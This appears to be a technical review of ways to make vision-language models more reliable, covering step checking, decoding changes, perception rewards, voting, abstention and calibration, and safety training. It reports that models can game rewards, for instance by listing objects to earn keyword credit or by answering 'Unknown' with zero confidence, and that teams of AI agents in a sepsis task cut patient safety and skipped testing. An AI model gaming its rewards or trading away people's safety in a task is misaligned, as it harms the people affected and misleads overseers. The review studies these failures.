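CoRGI's largest reported gains are over direct answers. On VCR questions that ask for the right explanation, it raised LLaVA-1.6's score from 37.1% to 53.0%, but an ordinary chain of thought reached 50.7%. Across five benchmarks and three models, CoRGI's average gain over ordinary chains was about 2 points. CoRGI makes six model calls when four steps need checking, so the fair comparison would be with a majority vote over six chains.

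CoRGI has two structural weaknesses. It leaves the chain unchanged, so one early misreading can make every later step wrong before the check begins. And if the same model writes the chain and describes the regions, it can make the same mistake twice.

Uppaal and colleagues' method intervenes earlier. A stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finds the first step that makes a false claim about the image. The original model rewrites that step, making up to three attempts, and continues from there.

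| Test, with ThinkLite-VL | False claims before | False claims after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 4.8% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| HallusionBench | 22.0% | 7.9% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| MMVP | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 39.7% |

The setup itself would produce some of the drop in false claims, because the checker and the final judge are closely related models that nearly always agreed. The gain in accuracy is better evidence because it is measured against an answer key, but it depends on the checker. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the checker, false claims on MMVP fell to 2.1%, but accuracy also fell, to 32.0%. When ThinkLite-VL checked itself, most of the false claims remained. OpenVLThinker lost 3 points of accuracy even with the Claude checker.

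The model also failed to repair 2,217 of the 5,532 steps it tried to rewrite, or 40%. If a model can't detect a detail, prompting it to look again helps little, so the system should pass the step to a tool or a person. If a stronger model is available as a checker, it's also worth testing how well that model answers the questions by itself.

### Changing how the model picks words

Two methods adjust the token probabilities while the model writes, and they correct opposite failures.

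Ma and colleagues' method favours words that the image supports. It measures how strongly each visual token points to a candidate word. If the support is concentrated in a few patches, the word has low visual entropy, and if it is spread thinly over the whole picture, the entropy is high. When the entropy passes a threshold, the method multiplies each word's probability by

e^(−αE),

where E is the word's visual entropy, from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "chair" 55% and "stool" 45%, with entropies of 0.9 and 0.2. At the recommended α of 0.75, "chair" falls to 42% and "stool" rises to 58%.

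The hallucination rate in PixelReasoner's descriptions fell from 22.0% to 15.4%, and two other models improved by similar amounts. Scores on MathVista rose by about one point, which could be due to chance. Applying the adjustment to every step lowered PixelReasoner's MathVista score from 62.6% to 61.4%, presumably because a sound inference often needs words that no image patch supports. The method adds little running time.

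Yamaguchi and colleagues' method makes the model use its chain. It computes one set of probabilities from the image and question and another from the chain and question, then multiplies them:

p(word | image, question) × p(word | chain, question)^λ,

where λ sets the weight of the chain. If the image alone gives "red" 60% and "blue" 40%, and the chain alone gives them 20% and 80%, the combined probability of "blue" is 73% when λ is 1.

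With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this method raised accuracy on MathVista to 70.6%, from 64.7% with a direct answer and 61.3% with an ordinary chain. On one model, it took 1.7 times as long as a direct answer and slightly less time than an ordinary chain, but it needs more memory. A bad chain also does more harm. With chains about other images, Qwen's accuracy on GQA fell from 61.9% to 41.7%, so the method suits systems whose chains are mostly accurate.

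### Rewards for perception

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer gives a model no direct reason to keep looking at the image. Remember-R1 adds three rewards to the one for a correct answer:

- **Keywords:** the chain mentions things that are visible in the image, with more credit for later mentions.
- **Memory:** attention to the image does not fall between the start and end of the chain. The reward is 1 plus the final share minus the initial share, so a fall from 0.30 to 0.12 earns 0.82.
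- **Region:** attention goes to the parts of the image that matter for the question, with more weight on later steps.

Chen and colleagues had a model annotate about 39,000 training examples with keywords and regions, and people corrected the annotations. This makes the method expensive to prepare, but the finished model costs no more to run. They compared several models with 7 billion parameters:

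| Model | MathVista | RealWorldQA (everyday photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| VLAA-Thinking | 68.0% | 65.4% |
| TVC, which shows the image again | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Remember-R1 | 69.8% | 69.7% |

Most of the gain on mathematics probably comes from reasoning training in general, because VLAA-Thinking improved almost as much. On everyday photographs, however, VLAA-Thinking did worse than the ordinary model, while Remember-R1 did not. The models also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't show that the visual rewards caused the difference, or that showing the image again is useless.

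A model could also exploit these rewards through shortcuts, such as listing objects near the end of its chain to earn the keyword reward. Because the four rewards are added together, a wrong answer with visual rewards of 2.5 would score higher than a right answer with visual rewards of 1.3, which totals 2.3 with the 1 point for correctness. Developers can prevent this by making the correctness reward large enough.

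### Voting on visual questions

In *Diversity Matters*, Tong, Hou and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers per question from each of seven open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Voting among these answers added 2 to 4 points when the models wrote a chain of thought and usually less than 1 when they answered directly. Larger models gained least because their answers hardly varied. Picking the longest chain, or the one that used words such as "alternatively" most often, did not help.

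With several different models, Tong and colleagues use confidence instead of counting votes. They run each model 16 times and calculate the entropy of its answers,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K,

where pₖ is the share of runs that gave option k and K is the number of options. The system returns the favourite answer of the model with the lowest entropy. Suppose a strong model picks C in 15 of 16 runs, and three weaker ones each pick B nine times and split the rest between A and D. A vote over all 64 runs returns B, by 27 to 15. The strong model's entropy is 0.17 and the others' is about 0.7, so the entropy rule returns C.

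| Group | Best single model | Plain vote | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models from different families, 7 to 12 billion parameters | 61.3% | 63.8% | 66.6% |
| Four Qwen2.5-VL models, 3 to 72 billion parameters | 69.9% | 68.8% | 71.7% |

These are averages over the six benchmarks. The method takes 64 runs per question, so a fair comparison would give the best model the same number. It also assumes that the most consistent model is the most accurate. Model A in the egg example would answer 5 every time, so its entropy would be zero and the method would select it. Tong and colleagues improved the results by training a small classifier on labelled questions to discount models that are often confidently wrong.

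### Can drawing improve reasoning?

The methods described so far try to limit the errors caused by reasoning about images in words. Some researchers argue that images can also help a model reason, even when the question is in text. For example, a sketch of a geometry problem directly shows which lines cross, which a chain of thought would have to describe in words.

In *Visual Sketchpad* (2024), Yushi Hu and colleagues let GPT-4o write code that drew lines, graphs and boxes, then look at the result before continuing. Performance was on average 12.7% higher on mathematical tasks, which included geometry, graph problems and chess, and 8.6% higher on visual tasks than for the same models without sketching. The system could also run code and, on the visual tasks, call specialised vision models, so some of the benefit may have come from calculation or detection rather than drawing.

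Chengzu Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025) by training the same model in two ways on simple spatial puzzles. One version generated a picture of the situation after each move, and the other reasoned in text. On FrozenLake, where a character has to cross ice without falling into holes, the version with pictures was more than 20 percentage points more accurate. On two simpler puzzles, text did at least as well. Text works when the model can write down every position correctly, and pictures seem to help when the list of positions becomes long and error-prone.

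Both studies used older models, and current ones are much better at text reasoning and code. A new trial should compare drawing with two baselines at the same budget. In the first, the model reasons only in text. In the second, it writes and runs the same drawing code but gets back only the calculated coordinates, without the picture. If the second baseline does as well as drawing, the picture adds nothing. The developer should also inspect the drawings, because a model that draws a triangle wrongly and then relies on the drawing has introduced a visual error of its own.

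### Choosing and testing a remedy

Developers need access to a model's internals to change token probabilities or add rewards for attention. Without that access, they can still use cropping, tools, step checks and voting, which work with almost any commercial model.

The choice among these methods should depend on why the model fails. If it misses small details, the system should crop the image, and if it misreads printed text or numbers, the system should use a text-recognition tool. If the answer stays the same when the image changes, the system needs an independent description of the decisive region, preferably from a different model. If the model fails even with a correct description, better vision won't help.

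The best test set consists of pairs of images that differ in one detail and have different answers. A system should get credit only when it answers both correctly, so that a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Separate averages for the two sets of images don't show how often a model gets both images in a pair right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.0% and 82.8% on VFaith, so it could have answered both correctly for anywhere from 71.8% to 82.8% of the pairs.

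## Deciding when a system should not answer

Even with every method described so far, a system will make some errors. It can become more dependable by declining questions it would probably get wrong. This kind of abstention depends only on the risk of error, unlike the refusal of a harmful request.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

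| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |

When instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so their knowledge is about equal. Abstaining lowered GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 56. When it does answer, it is still wrong more often than right, but its answers are twice as likely to be right as o4-mini's.

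### Calibration and ranking

To abstain well, a system needs a confidence score for each answer. Ideally the scores are calibrated, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in the bin.

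The score should also rank right answers above wrong ones, a property called discrimination in the Princeton reliability metrics. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 95% on 400 of them, 80% on 300, 60% on 200 and 30% on 100, and is perfectly calibrated. Declining every question below a threshold has these effects:

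| Lowest confidence accepted | Share answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 770 | 230 | 23.0% |
| 60% | 90% | 740 | 160 | 17.8% |
| 80% | 70% | 620 | 80 | 11.4% |
| 95% | 40% | 380 | 20 | 5.0% |

Plotting the error rate against the share answered gives a risk-coverage curve, which shows what each reduction in errors costs in unanswered questions.

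The AUROC here is 0.80. A second system that is right equally often and reports 77% confidence for every answer is also perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold lowers its error rate. If the first system halved all its scores, it would be badly calibrated, but its curve would stay the same and the developer would only need to halve the thresholds. The ranking of answers therefore determines how much abstention can reduce the error rate, and calibration makes the right threshold easy to find.

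### Why grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 article, argues that developers who select models by such scores end up favouring models that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

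Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero when p / (1 − p) is greater than L. Setting L = t / (1 − t) makes answering worthwhile exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% therefore corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points and 90% to 9 points. (The 2025 version misprints the second penalty as 2.)

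The system in the example above would earn these totals:

| Penalty | Threshold | Answers everything | Answers at 60% or more | At 80% or more | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 770 | 740 | 620 | 380 |
| 1 | 50% | 540 | 580 | 540 | 360 |
| 3 | 75% | 80 | 260 | 380 | 320 |
| 9 | 90% | −1,300 | −700 | −100 | 200 |

Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers isn't enough to make it abstain when it should. In early 2026, Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how SimpleQA answers would be scored. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

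### Objections to the argument

OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that greater accuracy will not eliminate the problem, because some questions, such as the date of someone's unlisted birthday, have no available answer, however large the model or good its search. Tests for invented facts already exist, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they rarely reach the main leaderboards, where a model still loses points for abstaining more often.

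They also accept the criticism that users seldom state a penalty, so a model that follows stated penalties may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary request. They accept, too, that a choice between right, wrong and no answer leaves out useful replies such as "probably in autumn".

The calculation proves that guessing raises scores, but not that leaderboards are the main reason models guess. Developers can resist the incentive leaderboards create, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy.

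### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in reinforcement learning so that guessing with high confidence no longer pays. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

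p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The slope of this expression in q is 2(p − q), so the average reward is highest when q equals p. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model also gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 for reporting 60% confidence and 0.20 for reporting 100%.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training for correctness. They then compared several sources of confidence on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

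| Source of confidence | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Stated, after training with the new reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Probe on the model's internal activity | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
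| Second model trained to judge answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but a large error remained on other kinds. Its advantage in ranking answers was clear only on the other datasets. On HotpotQA itself, token probability ranked answers slightly better, although it was badly calibrated. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, since asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

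#### Rewards that backfire

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If the squared error counted twice, the best average reward would be p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The model could then earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, observed this with Qwen2.5-3B on a similar version of HotpotQA:

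| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the squared error barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to zero on another. Developers who train models for confidence should therefore track accuracy on hard questions separately.

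Tan and colleagues also prove that the penalty rule and Damani and colleagues' reward belong to the same family. Suppose a quiz's threshold t is random, with probability density proportional to 1 − t, so that low thresholds are more likely, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t. The model's average score under the penalty rule then equals Damani and colleagues' reward.

#### Confidence that hardly varies

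*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different limitation, which is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses a model produces, and so rarely reinforces low confidence. Before any confidence training, three small reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they stated high confidence even in wrong answers. Training Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward lowered its calibration error but did not make its confidence better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. From an easier mathematics test to a harder one, the trained model's accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

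CalibSFT adds supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The base model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each response is halfway between the question's success rate and that response's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the target is 80% for a right response and 30% for a wrong one. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for every target value, and the model learns the reasoning only from right responses. Across 16 benchmarks, CalibSFT improved both calibration and ranking for five reinforcement learning methods, with similar accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) takes a different approach and also rewards the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

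### Signals that need no new training

A developer who can't retrain the model can ask it to state its confidence, but the results above suggest that the stated score may carry almost no information. Token probabilities are more promising where the provider exposes them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's rescaled probabilities predicted both its errors and its decisions to abstain. With no threshold specified, it abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%. Token probabilities are harder to interpret for reasoning models, which often reach an answer in the chain of thought and then write it out with a probability near 1.

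#### Agreement between runs

Disagreement between runs is a useful warning sign for any model. Kalai and colleagues had each of the four frontier models answer every SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and the system abstained if they weren't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with the check |
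|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed a third to two thirds of the errors and required a second answer and a short comparison. Ordinary accuracy fell for all four models, so the change would have looked like a decline on a standard leaderboard.

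#### Agreement between models

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested abstention with groups of five models drawn from a pool of 38. A group answered only if enough members gave the same answer. The results below are averages over ten benchmarks for the 200 groups whose members wrote most differently from one another, as measured by how poorly their replies to unrelated prompts compressed together.

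| Votes required | Questions answered, per 100 | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 83.9 | 72.4 | 11.4 |
| 4 of 5 | 55.7 | 50.7 | 5.0 |
| 5 of 5 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 1.4 |

These totals make strict agreement look better than it is, because a larger share of the answers comes from the easy benchmarks under the stricter rule. In the totals, the error rate among answers falls from 14% with three votes to 9% with four. When Tieman and Markou calculated accuracy among answers within each benchmark and then averaged, it was 83.6% with three votes and 84.3% with four. The best member of each group, chosen on separate questions, got 84.7% right by itself, so a vote among different models is mainly useful here as a warning.

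#### When agreement misleads

On Humanity's Last Exam, at least three of the five models agreed on the right answer for 11.2% of questions and on a wrong answer for 42.7%, so when a majority agreed, it was wrong about four times out of five. On AIME, the majority was right on 71.1% of problems and wrong on 0.2%. Each AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so models that make unrelated mistakes seldom give the same wrong answer.

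Even a strict rule, under which a system answers only when all its models agree, does not prevent wrong answers when the models make the same mistake. Consider a hypothetical set of 100 questions. On 95 of them, each model is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and wrong answers never match. On the other five, every model gives the same wrong answer, so the system answers all five incorrectly.

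| Models | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0 | 24.0 | 24% |
| 3 | 48.6 | 5.0 | 9% |
| 5 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 14% |
| 10 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 33% |

When a system answers only if several models agree, two or three models can be enough to filter out independent mistakes. Requiring more models to agree then removes correct answers but not the misconceptions that all the models share, so the error rate among the remaining answers rises. The same applies to repeated runs of one model. Disagreement is a good reason to doubt an answer, but agreement is good evidence for it only on questions where errors tend to differ.

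#### A verifier's score

A verifier can catch a shared misconception if it uses different evidence, such as a test, a calculation or a source document. A trained judge is less dependable on unfamiliar material. When trained on mathematics, the judge in Damani and colleagues' study had an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics but only 0.55 on other subjects. Developers should therefore compare a verifier with less expensive signals on their own questions before paying for a second model.

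### Setting and maintaining a threshold

1. Choose the cost of an error. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, L is 9 and the system should answer only above 90%. This assumes that declining is worth nothing. If declining is worth v points, the threshold becomes (L + v) / (L + 1). With a reviewer who resolves declined cases for a net value of half a point, it rises to 95%.

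2. Set the threshold on held-out data. Run the system on several hundred graded questions from its intended use, record the signal for each answer, and calculate the total score at every possible threshold. Choose the best one, then measure its error rate on a second set of questions, because the winning threshold partly reflects luck. If 20 of 400 accepted answers are wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

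3. Decide where declined cases go. A person, a tool with new information or a stronger model can take them. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trains a small model's confidence for work alongside a larger one. The stronger check needs its own test on declined cases, since these are harder than average and its overall accuracy will be a poor guide.

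4. Watch for drift. A threshold can stop working when users ask new kinds of question or the provider updates the model, and the share of questions answered may not change when this happens. Each month, someone should grade a random sample of accepted answers and compare the error rate with the one from step 2. Grading some declined cases as well shows whether the system is turning away questions it could have answered. If either result has moved by more than chance would explain, the developer should repeat step 2 with recent questions.

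## Combining the methods

No single method fixes every kind of failure, so a reliable system usually needs several. But the methods overlap in what they fix, and adding one can make another less effective.

### Why gains do not add

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the 100 wrong answers, a majority vote corrects 40 and a verifier corrects 50. Both methods correct the same 30 answers, so together they correct 40 + 50 − 30 = 60.

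| System | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 900 | 90% |
| With the vote | 940 | 94% |
| With the verifier | 950 | 95% |
| With both | 960 | 96% |

If the separate gains had added up, the result would have been 99%. A developer who already uses the vote still has to run the full verifier to correct 20 more answers.

Different methods often catch the same errors because some errors are easy for almost any method to catch. Voting removes an arithmetic slip that occurs in one run out of five, and a verifier also catches it. A misreading that every run repeats is hard for both methods to catch, at least if the verifier uses the same model.

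The example assumes that neither method turns right answers into wrong ones. If the verifier did this to 1% of the right answers, adding it to the vote would fix 20 failures and create about nine new ones.

Combining methods sometimes helps more than their separate gains added together. Drawing ten answers and returning one at random is no better than a single run, and a verifier given only one answer can reject it but not replace it. A verifier given all ten can pick out a correct one.

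### How one method can undo another

Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a report on a vision-language model trained for safety, describes how models tended to lose their safe behaviour when developers later trained them on complex tasks. The reverse order also has a drawback, because of the safety tax. The lab therefore trained general skills first, then mixed safety and general tasks in a second stage. The report gives no figures for the forgetting, so the size of the problem is unclear.

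Methods can also conflict when the system answers questions. Reinforcement learning can stop the model from producing rare correct solutions that a verifier needs, and debate can make agreement an unreliable signal for when to abstain.

The damage may affect an ability the developer isn't monitoring. SafeWork-R1 scored 74.9% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, while its starting model scored 86.3%. The lab describes this as no significant drop, but 11 points could matter in a larger system. Voting requires answers in a fixed format, and agents in a team must follow the coordinator's instructions.

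### Switching each part on and off

A full test of two methods has four versions: neither method, each one alone, and both. The interaction is the accuracy with both, minus the accuracy with each one alone, plus the accuracy with neither. In the example above, it is 96 − 94 − 95 + 90 = −3 points. A negative result means the methods overlap or conflict, and a positive one means they reinforce each other.

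Interactions are harder to measure than accuracy because the errors in four scores accumulate. If each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the interaction has a standard error of 2 points. Halving that takes four times as many questions. Using the same questions for every version usually helps because differences in their difficulty largely cancel.

Testing every combination of five methods would require 32 versions of the system, so developers often test the full system and then remove one method at a time. This can make overlapping methods look useless. In the example, removing the vote lowers the score by 1 point and removing the verifier lowers it by 2, but removing both lowers it by 6. Developers should therefore also test removing pairs of methods that are likely to fix the same failures.

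Every version needs the same compute budget. If the full system uses six calls to generate answers and four to check them, the version without the verifier should vote over ten answers. For a training method, the comparison model should receive the same amount of training without the component being tested.

### When harmless text and a harmless image make a risky request

A filter that examines text and images separately can miss a danger that arises only from the two together. *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of two cleaning products and a question about how much to use. Neither the photograph nor the question is alarming alone, but some cleaning products release a poisonous gas when mixed.

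A model that treats the request as arithmetic will calculate the quantities. To respond safely, it has to recognise the products, recall what happens when they mix and warn the user. It can fail because it misperceives the products, lacks the relevant knowledge or never considers the danger in its chain of thought. Because safety here depends partly on reasoning, several groups have tried to train the two together.

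### Training for safety and visual reasoning together

SafeWork-R1 is the most ambitious of these attempts. Shanghai AI Lab started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B and trained it in four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought.
2. Reinforcement learning on general tasks, then on a mixture of safety, ethical and general tasks.
3. Reinforcement learning that favours shorter reasoning, because long chains often contained sensitive material even when the final answer was safe.
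4. Reinforcement learning with web search, in which the model updates its stated confidence as it reads.

Three trained verifiers, for safety, values and knowledge, supplied rewards. The knowledge verifier also penalises right answers that look like guesses.

The model's average safety score on four tests rose from 63.4% to 89.2%, compared with 84.1% for GPT-4.1, the best of the other models tested. Its average accuracy on five reasoning tests rose from 61.2% to 68.9%. It also accepted 99.2% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 91.2%. On four sets of search questions, the share of confident wrong answers fell from 43% to 8%.

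These results show that safety and reasoning can improve together, but they don't rule out that the safety training held reasoning back. The starting model had not had the same reasoning training, which could have raised accuracy further without the safety part. A text-only version gives a better idea of the effect of safety training, because Shanghai AI Lab started from a model in the DeepSeek-R1 family that could already reason well. Harmful responses on one test fell from 62.0% to 0.2%. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 1.0 on GPQA, but rose by 7 to 9 points on three other tests. The general tasks in the training may have offset some of the harm that safety training did to reasoning.

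The lab's tests of resistance to manipulation are less convincing, because the same safety verifier supplied the training rewards and graded the tests. Staff who read some of the conversations found harmful content that the verifier had scored as mild.

#### Correcting unsafe responses during training

In *SaFeR-VLM*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models to correct themselves. They selected 10,000 examples on which seven models had given middling and inconsistent responses. During training, the model writes five responses to each example, and a judge model flags the unsafe ones. The model being trained then explains what was wrong with each unsafe response and writes a new one. The judge scores the reasoning and the answer separately, penalizing invented details and contradictions, and GRPO reinforces the higher-scoring responses.

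With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average safety on six tests rose from 49.3% to 81.9% and helpfulness from 73.3% to 84.5%. The best competing safety method for models of this size reached 55.0% on safety. A refusal counted as safe only if it explained the risk and offered a safe alternative, so the starting score of 49.3% doesn't mean that half the responses were harmful.

Yi and colleagues also added the parts step by step to a model with 3 billion parameters:

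| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| Reward for the answer | 58.6% | 71.2% |
| Reward for the reasoning | 57.7% | 71.4% |
| Both rewards | 63.8% | 75.2% |
| Both rewards and self-correction | 70.2% | 79.0% |

The two rewards raised safety by 22.8 and 21.9 points separately but only 28.0 together, so their gains mostly overlapped. Self-correction added another 6.3 points, but nobody tested it without the rewards, and it required extra generation during training.

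#### Learning from the step where a chain goes wrong

Cai and colleagues' method, Safety-aware Reasoning Path Optimization (SRPO), works on individual reasoning steps. A team of agents created its 4,779 training examples by generating risky combinations, explaining the danger and checking the results, and people then revised the examples.

SRPO has two stages. In the first, the model continues a reference chain from each step until it has produced one continuation that ends in the correct safe answer and one that doesn't. In the second, training makes the reference chain more likely and favours the good continuation over the bad one. The loss for each pair is

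−k log(p₊ / (p₊ + p₋)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of the good and bad continuations and k sets the strength. With k = 1, the loss is 0.69 when the two are equally likely and 0.22 when the good one is four times as likely. Since the two continuations share the same beginning, this part of the training targets what differs after the split.

Cai and colleagues compared SRPO with supervised fine-tuning and two standard methods that learn from pairs of whole responses. SRPO did best on all six safety tests. One of these was the researchers' own test, which they had also used to choose a setting for SRPO, so the other five are better evidence.

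| Method and starting model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWork-R1, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.4% | 89.2% | 61.2% before, 68.9% after |
| SaFeR-VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.3% | 81.9% | Not tested |
| SRPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.6% | 76.2% | Not tested |

The methods can't be ranked by their safety scores, because the studies used different tests and scoring rules. Even on MSSBench, which all three studies used, Qwen2.5-VL-7B without additional training scored 51.7% in one study, 10.5% in another and 55.4% in the third. The last two methods may also reduce reasoning accuracy, an effect called a safety tax, but nobody has measured this. Helpfulness ratings from an AI judge can't replace tests of accuracy on mathematics or charts.

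### Using altered images to test agents

When several agents discuss a picture, one that has misread it can persuade the others. Liang, Wei and Zheng (2025), in *Multi-Agent Undercover Gaming*, try to expose such agents with a game:

1. An image editor changes a detail that matters to the question, for example by replacing a glass with a red cup.
2. One agent, the "undercover" agent, receives the altered image. The others receive the original.
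3. The agents explain what they see and vote on which of them is undercover.
4. Once they have voted out the right agent, the others discuss the original image and answer the question.

Unlike ordinary debate, the game has a known solution, so the software can check whether the agents found it. The game also gives them a reason to describe details precisely. But an undercover agent that describes its altered image accurately isn't hallucinating, and an agent that misreads the original may survive the vote. Finding the undercover agent is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than the study suggests.

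The results with Qwen2.5-VL-7B were:

| Method | MMMU | MMStar | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 45.0% | 61.2% | 46.4% |
| One agent revising its answer | 45.8% | 61.5% | 48.8% |
| Debate with a vote | 44.7% | 57.4% | 37.8% |
| Debate with a judge | 47.4% | 62.3% | 50.2% |
| Undercover game | 50.3% | 63.8% | 53.8% |

Liang and colleagues did not compare the game with a majority vote over the same number of independent answers, and they do not report how many model calls the game used. The missing comparison matters because voting alone added 2 to 4 points in Tong and colleagues' tests of visual questions. With a stronger model, InternVL3-14B, the game gained only 0.4 to 2.9 points over a single agent.

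The scores at different numbers of rounds raise further doubt. With no discussion before the vote, the Qwen system scored 47.9% on MMMU, already achieving more than half of its eventual gain. One round of discussion gave the reported 50.3%, and a second lowered the score to 48.0%. Removing the altered images reduced the score by 1.1 points on MMMU and 3.6 on HallusionBench, so they probably contribute something, but a matched vote might contribute as much.

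### Does one model's safety carry over to a team?

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine copies (one manager and eight programmers). In one task, the single agents and the teams had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

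No program could meet both the safety and cost targets, because treating 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis and nobody else would already cost $1,445 on average. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and teams usually chose less safety than a single agent did. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team with Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6.

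The models ranked differently on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The safety of a single agent therefore doesn't predict how safe a team of its copies will be, and neither does the team's safety on another task.

#### Diffusion of responsibility

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when members of a group fail to prevent a harm that each would have prevented alone. In the sepsis teams, each programmer worked on one module. The agents were less likely to test the whole program and discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did discover it.

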